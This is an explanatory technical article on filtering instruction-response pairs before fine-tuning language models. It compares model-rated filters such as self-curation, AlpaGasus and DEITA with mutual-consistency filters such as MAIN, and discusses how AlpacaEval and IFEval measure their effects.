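# Filtering instruction-response pairs before fine-tuning: rating scores, mutual-consistency checks and unfiltered data

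## What a filter for instruction data does and how its effect is measured

Filtering instruction data means choosing which instruction-response pairs to leave out before a language model trains on them. This training is called supervised fine-tuning. A language model first learns from ordinary text to assign a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next, which makes it good at continuing text but poor at doing what a user asks. Wang, Kordi and colleagues found in *Self-Instruct* (2022) that the original GPT-3, prompted with a task description, mostly produced irrelevant and repetitive text. Supervised fine-tuning continues the training on pairs of an instruction and the response the model should learn to give. On 119 tasks not included in this training, fine-tuning raised GPT-3's score for word overlap with the reference answers from 6.8 to 39.9.

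Many instruction-response pairs are faulty, and a model fine-tuned on them learns from the faulty ones too. Some filters use a model to rate each pair, and others test whether a model can regenerate one half of a pair from the other. Both kinds use computing time and discard data, so a filter is worthwhile only if training with it produces a better model than the same training without it.

### Where pairs come from

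The first instruction collections reused older datasets for tasks such as question answering. Researchers wrote a template and a program inserted each old example into it, so one mistake could affect a whole task. In *DONKII*, Weber-Genzel, Litschko and colleagues (2023) compared an early version of one such collection, Super-Natural Instructions, with its peer-reviewed version. Outputs had changed in 455 of the 1,613 tasks they examined. In 17 of those tasks, expert annotators agreed that at least 90% of the changed examples had contained an error. One pair answered "Yes" when asked whether two sentences were paraphrases, although they reported the movements of different stock indices.

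People also write pairs from scratch, which is slow and expensive, and some may now have a language model do the writing. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) estimated that 33–46% of crowd workers used a language model for a summarising task. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed researchers who collect free text from crowd workers, and 44 of 100 had noticed model-written answers in their data. That figure doesn't measure the share of text that models wrote, which could be lower or much higher.

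Other collections are openly model-generated. Wang and colleagues started from 175 hand-written tasks and had GPT-3 write some 52,000 new instructions with about 82,000 worked examples. One of the researchers then checked 200 of the instructions. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of cases, but the output was a correct and acceptable response in only 58%, and every part was valid in 54%. Newer collections look much cleaner. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025, *Fixing It in Post*) used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to grade two large public collections, Tulu-3 and SmolTalk. It graded more than 80% of the instructions good or excellent and about 10% poor or very poor, usually because they were unclear or lacked context. These grades come from a model, and both collections had already gone through quality checks, so the results do not show what raw model output looks like.

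Another source of pairs is instruction backtranslation, which starts with existing responses and generates instructions for them. In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a model to do this on 3,200 human-written seed pairs. They then took 502,000 passages from web pages, treated each as a response, and had the model write an instruction for it. The name comes from machine translation, where a model generates source sentences for real target sentences. *FineInstructions* (2026) describes a related procedure that turns web documents into billions of pairs.

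The responses in such pairs are text that people wrote for other purposes. In one example from Li and colleagues, the passage advertises a sports-coaching business for people with disabilities. In the generated instruction, the owner of the business asks what to include in materials for parents. The passage could serve as those materials, but it doesn't advise the owner on what to include. *CYCLE-INSTRUCT* (2025) adds that the method produces many poor pairs and that its instructions inherit the narrowness of the small seed set.

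### The quality of each half and the fit between them

The coaching pair is faulty in a different way from a pair with bad arithmetic. Four invented pairs illustrate the difference.

| Pair | Instruction | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | Convert 5 kilometres to miles, to one decimal place. | 3.1 miles. |
| Wrong answer | At what temperature does water boil at sea level? | Water boils at 90 °C at sea level. |
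| Answer to another question | How do I get red wine out of a cotton shirt? | Keep red wine lying on its side in a cool, dark place, so that the cork stays moist. |
| Vague instruction | Make it better. | The museum opens at ten and closes at six, and entry is free on Sundays. |

The boiling-point response fits its question well, but its quality is bad because it is false. In the wine pair, each half is fine on its own, but the two don't fit together. The museum sentence is fine as a sentence, but thousands of others would fit "Make it better" equally well, so there is no way to tell from the instruction whether it is the right one.

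Hand checks often don't separate false outputs from mismatched ones. Annotators for *MUFFIN* (2023), a collection of 68,000 examples, judged separately whether the instruction describes a valid task, whether it suits the accompanying input text, and whether the output correctly responds to both. Wang and colleagues used nearly the same questions. The boiling-point pair and the wine pair both fail on the output question, so we can't tell from a figure like the 58% above how much is falsehood and how much is mismatch. Weber-Genzel and colleagues use finer error categories, including factual mistakes and underspecified inputs, and they create mismatches by swapping outputs between examples.

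Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), whose filter is covered below, start from the hypothesis in *MAIN* that a pair's quality depends on how well the instruction and response fit each other, not on the quality of each alone. This is too strong, because a fluent but false response can fit its question perfectly, as in the boiling-point pair. Djuhera and colleagues also found that in single-turn examples, poorly written instructions usually came with weaker responses, so a filter aimed at one of these faults will also catch some of the other.

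### Cross-entropy loss

Fine-tuning and many filters rely on the same number, the cross-entropy loss. It measures how badly a model predicted a text. For a response $R$ with tokens $r_1, \dots, r_T$ and an instruction $I$, the average loss per token is

$$L(R \mid I) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(r_t \mid I, r_1, \dots, r_{t-1}).$$

Suppose the instruction is "Where is the Louvre?" and the response has three tokens, "In central Paris". The model gives "In" a probability of 0.5, "central" 0.25 and "Paris" 0.8. The negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, which add up to 2.30 and average 0.77. If the same response follows "Where is the Prado?", a museum in Madrid, and the probability of "Paris" drops to 0.01 while the others stay the same, the sum rises to 6.68 and the average to 2.23. Because the response is the same, the whole increase comes from its poorer fit with the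 instruction.

Unusual phrasing raises the loss just as errors do. In the Louvre example, "central" has six times the loss of "Paris", though there is nothing wrong with it, because the model assigned it a lower probability. Length also raises the loss if a filter uses the sum instead of the average. A good response of 300 tokens at 0.77 each totals about 230, far more than the bad three-token answer.

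Fine-tuning adjusts the model to reduce this loss on the training responses. Li and colleagues, like many others, leave the instruction's tokens out of the sum. The procedure does not distinguish true responses from false ones, so the boiling-point pair will push the model towards "90" as strongly as a correct pair would push it towards "100".

Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested how well token probabilities expose faulty pairs. They ranked examples by several scores based on these probabilities, recorded during training, and measured how close to the top the faulty ones ranked. The best score, a plain average of the token probabilities, reached 84.3 on errors the researchers had planted, against 50.0 for a random order. It beat random order by much less on naturally occurring errors, which are the kind a practitioner will meet. It reached 48.1 against 34.9 in Super-Natural Instructions, and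 55.4 against 45.1 in Alpaca, a model-written collection. These results are for the best model size in each case.

### A score, a cut-off and two meanings of "unfiltered"

A filter scores every pair and keeps those on one side of a cut-off. *A Survey on Data Selection for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) writes the selected data as the set of all pairs $x$ whose score $G(x)$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. If the score is a loss, the filter keeps the pairs below the threshold instead.

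The cut-off can be a fixed score or a fixed number of pairs. Li and colleagues used a fixed score on a five-point scale. Of the 502,133 pairs available before filtering, 195,043 (39%) scored at least 4 and 41,821 (8%) scored at least 4.5. Yang and colleagues instead sorted their 502,000 pairs by cross-entropy and kept the best 16,800, about 3%.

Because filtering discards so much data, the result of a comparison depends heavily on what "unfiltered" means. It can mean the full candidate pool or a random subset of the same size as the filtered set, drawn without looking at the scores. Suppose a pool of 10,000 pairs contains 3,000 faulty ones, and a filter keeps 1,000 pairs, of which 100 are faulty. A random 1,000 would contain about 300 faulty pairs, so the filter selects better than chance. But the full pool contains 7,000 sound pairs and the filtered set only 900, so a model fine-tuned on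 the filtered set may well do better than one fine-tuned on the random subset and worse than one fine-tuned on the full pool.

Only a comparison with the equal-size random subset isolates the effect of the score, because the full pool differs from the filtered set in quantity as well as content. Someone who could train on the full pool needs that comparison too. Researchers do not always specify which one they report. When Yang and colleagues compared filters, they trained every version of the model on 20,000 examples, so their "without filtering" result does not come from training on all 502,000. Li and colleagues plotted results for sizes from 100 to 51,200 pairs and gave every dataset the same number of training steps at each size, so a difference in steps could not be mistaken for an effect of the data.

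### AlpacaEval

Most of the results below come from two tests. The first, AlpacaEval, is a set of 805 instructions that resemble what people typed into a public chatbot demonstration. The tested model and a fixed reference model both answer each instruction. A third model, the judge, compares the two answers and gives a probability that the tested model's is better. The win rate is the average of those probabilities, expressed as a percentage. A model compared with itself scores 50%.

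A win rate can be interpreted only if the reference model is known. Li and colleagues report 79.8% for a 33-billion-parameter model against text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI model, and Yang and colleagues use the same reference. A later version of the test uses GPT-4 Turbo, against which the small Alpaca model wins 2.6% of the time. Win rates also vary by chance. If each verdict is a plain win or loss, a result near 50% on 805 prompts has a standard error of just under 2 percentage points.

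The judge's preference for long answers is a larger problem. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own normal answers rose from 22.9% when it was told to be concise to 64.3% when it was told to give as much detail as possible. To correct for this, the paper fits a regression that predicts each verdict from the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, then calculates the win rate with the length difference set to zero. This narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. It also raised the correlation with the model ranking from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on anonymous answers, from 0.94 to 0.98.

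This bias can distort the measured effect of a filter because filtering changes the average length of the training responses. In Li and colleagues' pool, responses averaged 1,722 characters overall, 1,985 among those rated at least 4, and 1,663 among those rated at least 4.5. A model trained on longer responses will probably write longer ones, which alone can raise an uncorrected win rate.

The developers' page, tatsu-lab's *alpaca eval*, acknowledges that the instructions may not represent advanced use, that judges may favour style over factual accuracy, and that the test does not measure the risks a model could cause. The second limitation bears directly on the boiling-point pair, because a filter that let hundreds of confident falsehoods through might lower a model's score on this test only slightly.

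### IFEval

IFEval, introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023), measures instruction following without a judge. Its 541 prompts contain constraints that a short program can check, such as a minimum number of words, a required keyword, no commas, or an answer entirely in lower case. There are 25 types of constraint, and one prompt may combine several.

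The results are four percentages. Prompt-level accuracy counts a prompt as passed only if the response meets all its constraints, while instruction-level accuracy counts each constraint separately. If one response meets two of its prompt's three constraints and another meets its prompt's only constraint, prompt-level accuracy is 50% and instruction-level accuracy is 75%.

Each of these has a strict and a loose form. The strict check tests the response as written, so an email that must end with a certain phrase fails if that phrase is in bold. The loose check also tests versions with the bold and italic markers, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these removed, which makes eight versions including the original. A constraint passes if any version meets it, so loose scores are never lower than strict ones. The loose check can also pass responses that it shouldn't, since an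 answer that exceeds its word limit may fall within it once the first line is removed.

| Measure | What it counts | GPT-4 in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-level strict | prompts whose constraints all pass as written | 76.9% |
| Instruction-level strict | single constraints that pass as written | 83.6% |
| Prompt-level loose | prompts whose constraints each pass in some version | 79.3% |
| Instruction-level loose | single constraints that pass in some version | 85.4% |

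IFEval does not check whether a response's content is correct. One of its prompts asks who built the first artificial ice rink, with the answer to be given in fewer than 487 words, and the program counts the words without checking the name. The wine-storage advice in the table of invented pairs would pass such a test as easily as proper laundry advice. Language coverage is also narrow. *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026) notes that most tests with checkable constraints, including several harder successors to IFEval, still centre on English.

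AlpacaEval and IFEval measure different things, so a filter can look good on one and useless on the other. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) reports that selecting data improved results on a group of tests of knowledge and answer quality, but the full pool had the best average across the four IFEval measures. The paper concludes that following instructions depends more on broad coverage than on data quality. That may be so, but the full pool could also have done best because it is larger. Only a comparison between the selected data and a random subset of the same size would show whether the selection itself did any harm.

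## Rating pairs with a model and keeping the best

A score-based filter keeps the pairs that a model rates highest. To build one, developers must choose a rating model, write a rubric for it, convert its output to a number and set a minimum score. Some then train a better rating model on the pairs they kept and filter the pool again. The self-curation step of instruction backtranslation, from Li and colleagues, includes all of these stages.

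### The rating model and its rubric

Li and colleagues wanted a method that did not depend on a stronger model, so they had their own model rate its future training data. They fine-tuned LLaMA on the 3,200 seed pairs alone and prompted the resulting model, $M_0$, to grade each of the 502,133 candidates. The seed pairs had not taught $M_0$ to grade. It could do so only because they had taught it to answer instructions, and a request for a grade is an instruction.

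Simple rules had already removed web passages shorter than 600 or longer than 3,000 characters, passages with repetitive sentences, and passages under empty or all-capital headers. These rules take almost no compute, so it makes sense to apply them before running a model on the text.

The rubric has five levels, shortened here:

| Score | Description |
|---|---|
| 1 | Incomplete, vague, off-topic or not what the user asked for; includes promotional text and forum-style answers |
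| 2 | Covers most of the request, but not directly, such as a general method in place of the solution |
| 3 | Helpful and complete, but reads like a blog post, a web page or search results |
| 4 | Complete, clear and written from an AI assistant's perspective, with minor room for improvement |
| 5 | A perfect assistant's answer, with expert knowledge and no irrelevant sentences |

The difference between a 3 and a 4 depends largely on voice. A passage that answers the question fully but reads like a blog post gets a 3. This distinction is useful for filtering web text, because the trained model should sound like an assistant. It would be much less useful for model-written responses, since nearly all of them already do. None of the five descriptions mentions factual accuracy, though "expert knowledge" at level 5 comes closest. The wine pair should get a 1 for being off-topic, but the boiling-point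 pair could score high.

$M_0$ had to write a brief explanation and then put the score on the last line. A language model writes from left to right, so the explanation can influence the score only if it comes first.

### The cut-off and the second round

Li and colleagues kept 195,043 pairs (38.8%) with a cut-off of 4 and 41,821 pairs (8.3%) with a cut-off of 4.5, a difference of 153,222 pairs. The share kept depends on the cut-off, so the lower rate does not mean that 92% of the pool was bad. Li and colleagues also don't explain how a rubric with five whole-number levels produces a 4.5. It could come from averaging several ratings or from a model that writes "4.5". Anyone who repeats the procedure has to decide whether to allow fractional scores, because with whole numbers a cut-off of 4.5 is the same as a cut-off of 5.

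These counts come from the second round of rating. After the first, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a new model, $M_1$, on the seed pairs plus the pairs that $M_0$ had rated highly. They then used $M_1$ to rate the candidates again and trained the final model, $M_2$, on the seed pairs plus the pairs $M_1$ selected. They added a sentence to each training example to mark it as seed data or web data, so that the model could distinguish the two styles.

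A model that follows instructions better should also follow a rubric better, which is the reason for running a second round. On a small hand-labelled sample, $M_1$ picked out good pairs more reliably than $M_0$, and training on the selected pairs produced a better model. But $M_1$ was trained on pairs that $M_0$ rated highly, so a consistent error in the first round, such as overrating one style of answer, can carry over into the second.

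### A stronger outside model as the rater

*AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT to rate the 52,002 pairs of Alpaca, whose responses come from text-davinci-003. Its rubric is much less detailed than the self-curation rubric. ChatGPT had to rate the accuracy of each response from 0 to 5, without a description of what each score means, and give the score before the explanation. However, rating accuracy does directly target the boiling-point pair.

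The researchers looked at the distribution of scores and set the cut-off at 4.5, which kept 9,229 pairs, or 17.7%. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on these pairs took 14 minutes and cost an estimated $4.78, compared with 80 minutes and $27.31 for the full pool, not counting the time and cost of the 52,002 ratings. With GPT-4 as judge on four sets of test prompts, the model beat both one trained on the full pool and one trained on a random subset of equal size.

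A single cut-off can remove a larger share of some kinds of pair than of others. Chen and colleagues found 718 pairs that mentioned a programming language, and only 85 of them (11.8%) passed the cut-off. On coding, the 7-billion-parameter model did no better than the version trained on the full pool, which they attribute to the loss of these pairs. Separate cut-offs for each category would have kept the proportions but admitted some lower-rated code.

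### Ties

When Chen and colleagues lowered the cut-off to 4.0, the filter kept about 39,000 pairs instead of 9,229. Nearly 30,000 pairs, more than half of the pool, therefore scored at least 4 but less than 4.5. If the ratings are in half-point steps, all of these pairs scored 4. Someone who wanted 20,000 pairs would then have to take the top 9,229 and choose the rest from this group without help from the ratings.

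On a coarse scale, many pairs in a large pool get the same score. If 502,133 pairs receive whole-number scores from 1 to 5, at least one score must cover more than 100,000 pairs. Ties become even more common when a model gives a few scores much more often than the rest. In *Improving Data Efficiency via Curating LLM-Driven Rating Systems*, Pang, Wei and colleagues (2024) had three models rate 300,000 pairs from 0 to 5. GPT-4o-mini's ratings were spread over the middle of the range, but those from small Llama and Mistral models were concentrated at 3.

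Many sorting routines leave pairs with tied scores in the order of the file. If the pool is several datasets joined end to end, the "best" 10,000 pairs may then all come from the first dataset. Drawing at random from the tied pairs avoids this. Chen and colleagues did this to get training sets of 3,000 and 6,000 pairs from their 9,229.

A finer score can also separate tied pairs. If the rating model's token probabilities are available, the filter can replace the score with its expected value,

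$$\bar{s} = \sum_{k=1}^{5} k \, p(k),$$

where $p(k)$ is the probability of the score $k$. Suppose two pairs both receive a 4, with probability 0.6. If the remaining 0.4 is on 5 for one pair and on 3 for the other, their expected scores are 4.4 and 3.6. This works less well when the model explains itself first, because the explanation tends to settle the score before the model writes it.

Pang and colleagues sort pairs by rating and break ties by rarity, so the most unusual of the pairs rated 5 come first. To score rarity, they represent each pair as an embedding, a list of numbers designed to be similar for texts with similar meanings, and measure how far it lies from its neighbours. Garbled text is unusual too, so the filter has to use the ratings to remove it beforehand.

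Before sorting, they correct the ratings themselves. They assume that a pair and its two nearest neighbours deserve the same score, and use the pattern of agreement among neighbours to estimate how often the rating model errs. Let $N_i$ be the number of pairs rated $i$, $p_i$ the share of the pool that deserves $i$, $T_{ii}$ the probability that a deserving pair receives it, and $\tilde{p}_i$ the share that actually received it. The estimated number of wrong ratings is

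$$\tilde{N}_i = N_i \left(1 - \frac{T_{ii}\, p_i}{\tilde{p}_i}\right).$$

Suppose that 10,000 pairs in a pool of 100,000 received a 5, that 8% of the pool deserves a 5, and that a deserving pair receives one 75% of the time. The fraction of fives that are correct is 0.75 × 0.08 / 0.10 = 0.6, so about 4,000 of them are wrong. The filter changes the 4,000 fives that agree least with their neighbours.

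The assumption that neighbours deserve the same score is weakest for factual errors. "Water boils at 90 °C" and "Water boils at 100 °C" have very similar embeddings but deserve different scores. Pang and colleagues concede that small differences in wording can break the assumption. They argue that their ratings also cover qualities other than correctness, and that averaging over the whole pool limits the effect of these cases.

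### Trained scorers and a diversity rule

In *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023) dealt with near-identical scores by having ChatGPT rank and score versions of an instruction together. For "Create a birthday wish for someone who loves animals" and three increasingly elaborate versions of it, ChatGPT gave complexity scores of 8, 8, 7 and 8 when it rated each one separately, and 1, 2, 4 and 6 when it ranked and scored them together.

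Their filter, DEITA, builds on this comparison. The researchers started with 2,000 Alpaca pairs and had ChatGPT rewrite each instruction five times to make it more complex, which gave six versions. ChatGPT ranked and scored the six in one prompt, and a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model learned to predict the resulting complexity score $c$ from an instruction. They repeated the procedure with increasingly improved responses to train a second scorer, which predicts a quality score $q$ from the whole pair. The combined score is

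$$s = q \times c.$$

Because the two scores are multiplied, a pair needs to do well on both to rank high. A pair with $q = 5$ and $c = 1$ gets 5, while one with $q = 3$ and $c = 3$ gets 9. For a conversation with several turns, Liu and colleagues score each turn and add up the results, so a long conversation can outrank a short one just because it has more turns.

The quality scorer may also have learned from its training examples to reward longer, more detailed answers. The rewriting prompts call for more depth and detail. In one published example, four answers to a request for a book title recommend essentially the same book, but score 2, 3, 4 and 5 as they get longer.

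DEITA then sorts the pool by $s$ and goes down the list. It keeps each pair whose embedding is different enough from the nearest one already kept, and stops when it has the required number (6,000 or 10,000 in the main experiments). This diversity rule prevents the filter from choosing hundreds of near-copies of one high-scoring pair.

Implemented as published, the rule does the opposite of its stated aim. The paper defines $d$ as the cosine distance to the nearest kept pair and adds a new pair if $d < \tau$, with $\tau = 0.9$, which accepts near-copies and rejects the most distinctive pairs. The rule makes sense if $d$ is cosine similarity, which is 1 minus the distance. In their survey, Wang and colleagues instead describe DEITA as keeping pairs whose distance exceeds the threshold.

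These two corrections give different results if $\tau$ stays at 0.9. Requiring a similarity below 0.9 means requiring a distance above 0.1, which excludes only close copies. If the distance must instead exceed 0.9, few pairs in an ordinary pool would pass, because their embeddings would need to have almost nothing in common. Argilla's software version reports each pair's distance to its nearest neighbour, so a user can check the setting on a few known duplicates.

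Liu and colleagues tested the quality scorer on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions on which GPT-4 grades the answers out of 10. They fine-tuned models on 6,000 pairs selected from a 50,000-pair sample of a low-quality pool. The model scored 5.29 when the trained scorer was used to select the pairs, 4.44 when separate ChatGPT ratings were used, and 4.93 when pairs were picked at random from the pool. On a better pool, the trained scorer led to a score of 5.85, higher than separate ratings (5.61) but about the same as random selection (5.84). Ranking responses together therefore gave a better filter than rating them one at a time, but with a sample of this size it clearly beat random selection only on the low-quality pool.

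### Reward models

A reward model gives a response a single number that represents how much people would like it. Developers usually train it on comparisons in which a person has chosen the better of two responses to the same instruction. In the standard form, the probability that response $A$ beats response $B$ for instruction $I$ is

$$P(A \succ B \mid I) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(I,A) - r(I,B))}},$$

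where $r$ is the reward. Since $r$ can take any value, exact ties are rare, and the model can score a pair in one pass without writing an explanation.

In the formula, only the difference between two rewards for the same instruction affects the probability, which makes $r$ hard to use as a filter. If the model added 3 to its reward for every response to a cooking question, its predicted probabilities would stay the same, but a filter with a fixed cut-off would keep many more cooking pairs. A reward model is therefore better suited to choosing among responses to one instruction than to comparing pairs with different instructions, unless its developers have checked that its scores are comparable across instructions.

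InstructMining, a filter described in a survey by Wang and colleagues, uses the reward as one of several inputs. Its developers fine-tuned models on many subsets of data and measured each model's loss on a test set. They fitted a linear equation to predict this loss from the reward, the instruction's length and other measures. The reward's weight therefore depends on how well it predicted the results of training, so the method doesn't have to assume that people's preferences identify good training data.

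### What each rater learned to predict, and at what cost

Most of these raters learned to score something other than whether a pair would improve a model, and the filter uses that score as a substitute.

| Filter | What the rater learned to predict | Cost of rating |
|---|---|---|
| Self-curation (Li and colleagues) | Good responses to 3,200 seed instructions | About a million ratings over two rounds, all by the researchers' own models |
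| AlpaGasus (Chen and colleagues) | Nothing specific to the task; ChatGPT rates from a prompt | 52,002 ChatGPT ratings |
| DEITA (Liu and colleagues) | Scores ChatGPT gave when it compared six versions | ChatGPT calls for 2,000 examples, then two small scorers over the whole pool |
| Reward model | Which of two responses a person prefers | One pass per pair, after costly human comparisons |
| InstructMining | Test loss after fine-tuning | Many fine-tuning runs to fit the equation, then cheap measures for each pair |

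DEITA's costs grow slowly with the size of the pool. If each rewrite and each ranking takes one call, the 2,000 examples need about 24,000 calls for both scorers, however many pairs the scorers later rate. Liu and colleagues found it too expensive to have ChatGPT rate all 300,000 pairs in their pool, so they tested separate ratings on samples of 50,000.

Nuggets, another filter in Wang and colleagues' survey, measures a pair's usefulness more directly by placing it in the prompt as an example and testing how much it improves the model's performance on a fixed set of tasks. According to *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, this takes 2,000 passes through the model for each pair. At that rate, Li and colleagues' pool would need about a billion passes.

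### Scorers from 2025 and 2026

Some recent software keeps the early scorers and changes only the selection rule. OpenDCAI's *DeitaQualityFilter* (2025) rates pairs with a Llama-based quality scorer and by default keeps those that score at least 2.5. It has no complexity score or diversity rule, so DEITA's published results do not measure how well this filter works.

*Agentic Instruction Data Selection* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents DataMaster, a system that adapts its rubric to the data a user needs. The user describes that data, such as medical question answering, and a language model inspects the pool and decides how to filter it. The system selects relevant topics, writes rules for length or keywords, and scores how much the model being trained could learn from each pair. It then writes a rubric with a weight for each criterion and rates the remaining pairs in batches. Factual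 correctness might carry the most weight for medical questions, and logical rigour for mathematics.

As in DEITA, rating in batches lets the model compare pairs, but here the pairs have different instructions. A mediocre pair may score higher in a weak batch than in a strong one, yet the filter ranks scores from all batches together. Calls to the hosted model cost less than US$5 per selection task on average, excluding other computation such as measuring how much training on a single pair changes a model's parameters. In 12 of 18 single-domain settings, training on 10,000 selected pairs produced a better model than training on the full pool.

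Other work selects data without ratings. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026) scores an instruction by how much a model's sampled answers to it differ. The paper uses GPT-4o ratings only after selection, to describe samples of 1,000 pairs from each selected set. Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, tested simpler measures. For each measure, they sorted the pairs into low, middle and high groups with roughly equal numbers of tokens and fine-tuned a separate model on each group. The response ratio, which measures how much of a pair is the answer, predicted the value of the training data better than commonly used alternatives. Because it requires only a token count, it is a useful baseline for any filter that has a model read every pair.

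## Keeping pairs whose response can be regenerated from the instruction

A mutual-consistency filter needs no rubric. It measures how well one half of a pair predicts the other, so it can detect a mismatch like the one between the Prado question and "In central Paris".

MAIN, which Yang and colleagues presented at EMNLP in November 2025, uses this idea to clean pairs from instruction backtranslation. Its mutual filter keeps a web text if a forward model can recover it from the instruction a reverse model wrote for it. Researchers in machine translation and question answering had already built similar filters. Some scored the existing text, while others generated a new text and compared the two. The formula in the MAIN paper could describe either approach.

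### Forerunners in translation and question answering

Translation data from the web has the same problem as backtranslated instructions: both sentences may be fine, but one may not be a translation of the other. Junczys-Dowmunt (2018), in *Dual Conditional Cross-Entropy Filtering of Noisy Parallel Corpora*, cleaned a German-English web corpus of about a billion words. He trained two translation models on a million clean sentence pairs, one in each direction. For a German sentence $x$ and an English sentence $y$, the models then gave the average loss per word of each sentence given the other. The filter combined the two losses into one score, where lower is better:

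$$s(x,y) = |L(y \mid x) - L(x \mid y)| + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(L(y \mid x) + L(x \mid y)\big).$$

A pair with losses of 1.0 and 1.2 scores 0.2 + 1.1 = 1.3. A pair with losses of 0.4 and 3.0 scores 2.6 + 1.7 = 4.3, mostly because its two losses are so far apart. A real translation should be about equally predictable in both directions. A stock phrase such as "Read more" might be easy to predict when paired with many web sentences, but it barely helps the model predict them.

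At this stage, the models only calculate probabilities for sentences already in the corpus, without generating new ones. *Low-Resource Corpus Filtering using Multilingual Sentence Embeddings* (2019) calls this force-decoding the pair.

Junczys-Dowmunt selected 100 million words in several ways and trained a translation model on each selection. A model trained on clean data scored 33.9 BLEU, a measure of how closely a model's translations match human ones.

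| How the 100 million words were chosen | BLEU on the 2016 test |
|---|---|
| At random | 16.2 |
| Language check, then at random | 26.6 |
| Language check and full score | 35.1 |
| Language check and average loss only | 33.8 |
| Language check and disagreement only | 31.7 |
| Full score without the language check | 15.4 |

The language check was a simple program that kept only pairs with one German and one English sentence. Without it, the filter did slightly worse than random selection. Junczys-Dowmunt attributes this to the many web pairs that contain the same string twice, since a copy is very easy to predict. With the check, the filter did 8.5 points better than random selection.

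*Synthetic QA Corpora Generation with Roundtrip Consistency* (Alberti, Andor and colleagues, 2019) filtered question-answer pairs by generating a second answer to each question. One model picked a short answer from a passage, such as "1903" from a text about baseball. Another wrote a question for it: "when did the red sox first go to the world series". A third model then answered the question from the passage without being given the first answer. The filter kept the pair only if the two answers matched.

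Alberti and colleagues ran this check on 8 million passages with two sets of models, and 2.4 million and 3.2 million examples passed. In a small sample they checked by hand, 39% of the 46 examples that passed were correct, compared with 16% of the 44 that failed. If those rates held for a pool in which 30% of examples passed, about 23% of the pool would be correct. The filter would discard roughly half of those correct examples, and most of what it kept would be wrong. Even so, models pretrained on the filtered examples did better than models pretrained without the check. Alberti and colleagues only speculate about why.

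*Can LLMs Augment Low-Resource Reading Comprehension Datasets?* (2023) describes the same check with GPT-4 in every role. According to the paper, a cleaner set is worth the risk of discarding some good examples.

An exact match is a reasonable test for a date or a name but useless for a web article of several hundred words, because even an excellent model will almost never reproduce one word for word. A filter for long responses therefore has to measure partial success, using either the loss or a similarity score.

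### The MAIN training loop

Yang and colleagues start with two copies of the same base model, LLaMA-2-7B in their main experiments. One copy becomes the forward model $M_f$ and the other the reverse model $M_r$. Both learn from 3,200 human-written seed pairs from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations. Each round has four steps:

1. The reverse model writes a new instruction $\hat{I}$ for every seed response $R$.
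2. The forward model trains for one epoch, or one pass through the data, on the new pairs $(\hat{I}, R)$ and the original pairs $(I, R)$.
3. The updated forward model writes a new response $\hat{R}$ for every seed instruction $I$.
4. The reverse model trains for one epoch on the new pairs $(\hat{R}, I)$ and the original pairs.

With $L(R \mid I)$ again standing for the loss on a response given an instruction, the forward model minimises

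$$\mathcal{L}_f = \alpha\, L(R \mid \hat{I}) + (1-\alpha)\, L(R \mid I),$$

and the reverse model minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_r = \alpha\, L(I \mid \hat{R}) + (1-\alpha)\, L(I \mid R).$$

Both losses use human-written text as the target and model-written text only as input. A clumsy $\hat{R}$ can therefore make the reverse model less accurate, but it doesn't train either model to write clumsily. Instruction backtranslation has the same advantage.

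The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between new and original pairs. Yang and colleagues update it at each step, with this rule for the forward model:

$$\alpha = \frac{L(R \mid \hat{I})}{L(R \mid \hat{I}) + L(R \mid I)}.$$

They do not give a separate rule for the reverse model, but the natural counterpart uses the two terms of $\mathcal{L}_r$ in the same way.

Suppose the loss is 1.5 with the new instructions and 1.0 with the original ones. Then $\alpha$ is 0.6 and the weighted loss is 1.3. If the new instructions get worse and their loss rises to 3.0, $\alpha$ rises to 0.75. The rule therefore gives model-written instructions more weight when they predict the responses badly. This is odd, because Yang and colleagues introduce the rule partly to control noise from synthetic data. The effect may be mild in practice, since $\alpha$ reaches 0.8 only when the loss with the new instructions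 is four times the loss with the original ones. Yang and colleagues report that the changing weight worked better than five fixed values from 0.3 to 1.0.

An implementation of the rule should treat $\alpha$ as a constant when calculating gradients. With losses of 3.0 and 1.0, the weighted total is 2.50. If the loss on the original pairs rises from 1.0 to 1.1 and $\alpha$ changes with it, the total falls to 2.49 because the 3.0 loss now has less weight. Backpropagating through $\alpha$ could therefore make the model worse on its human-written pairs.

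The alternation also comes from machine translation, where researchers call it iterative back-translation or dual learning. *Dynamic Data Selection and Weighting for Iterative Back-Translation* (2020) describes the basic version, in which a model translates a batch of sentences from one language and the results train the model for the opposite direction. According to *When and Why is Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation Useless?* (2020), this kind of training can't recover if the initial model is too poor.

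That warning applies to the first round of MAIN. As printed, the algorithm sets the reverse model equal to the base model and uses it to write instructions before any training on the seed pairs. A base model is bad at this kind of task, so the first batch of instructions may be poor. The original pairs limit the damage because they're part of the training data in every round, whereas unsupervised translation has no such pairs to rely on. As a precaution, the reverse model could be trained on the seed pairs before the first round, which would take little compute.

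Yang and colleagues compare MAIN's loop to expectation-maximisation, a statistical method that alternates between estimating missing data and refitting a model. Each round of expectation-maximisation leaves the fit at least as good as before, but MAIN has no such guarantee. Its final model was best after three rounds and worse after four or more, which they attribute to overfitting.

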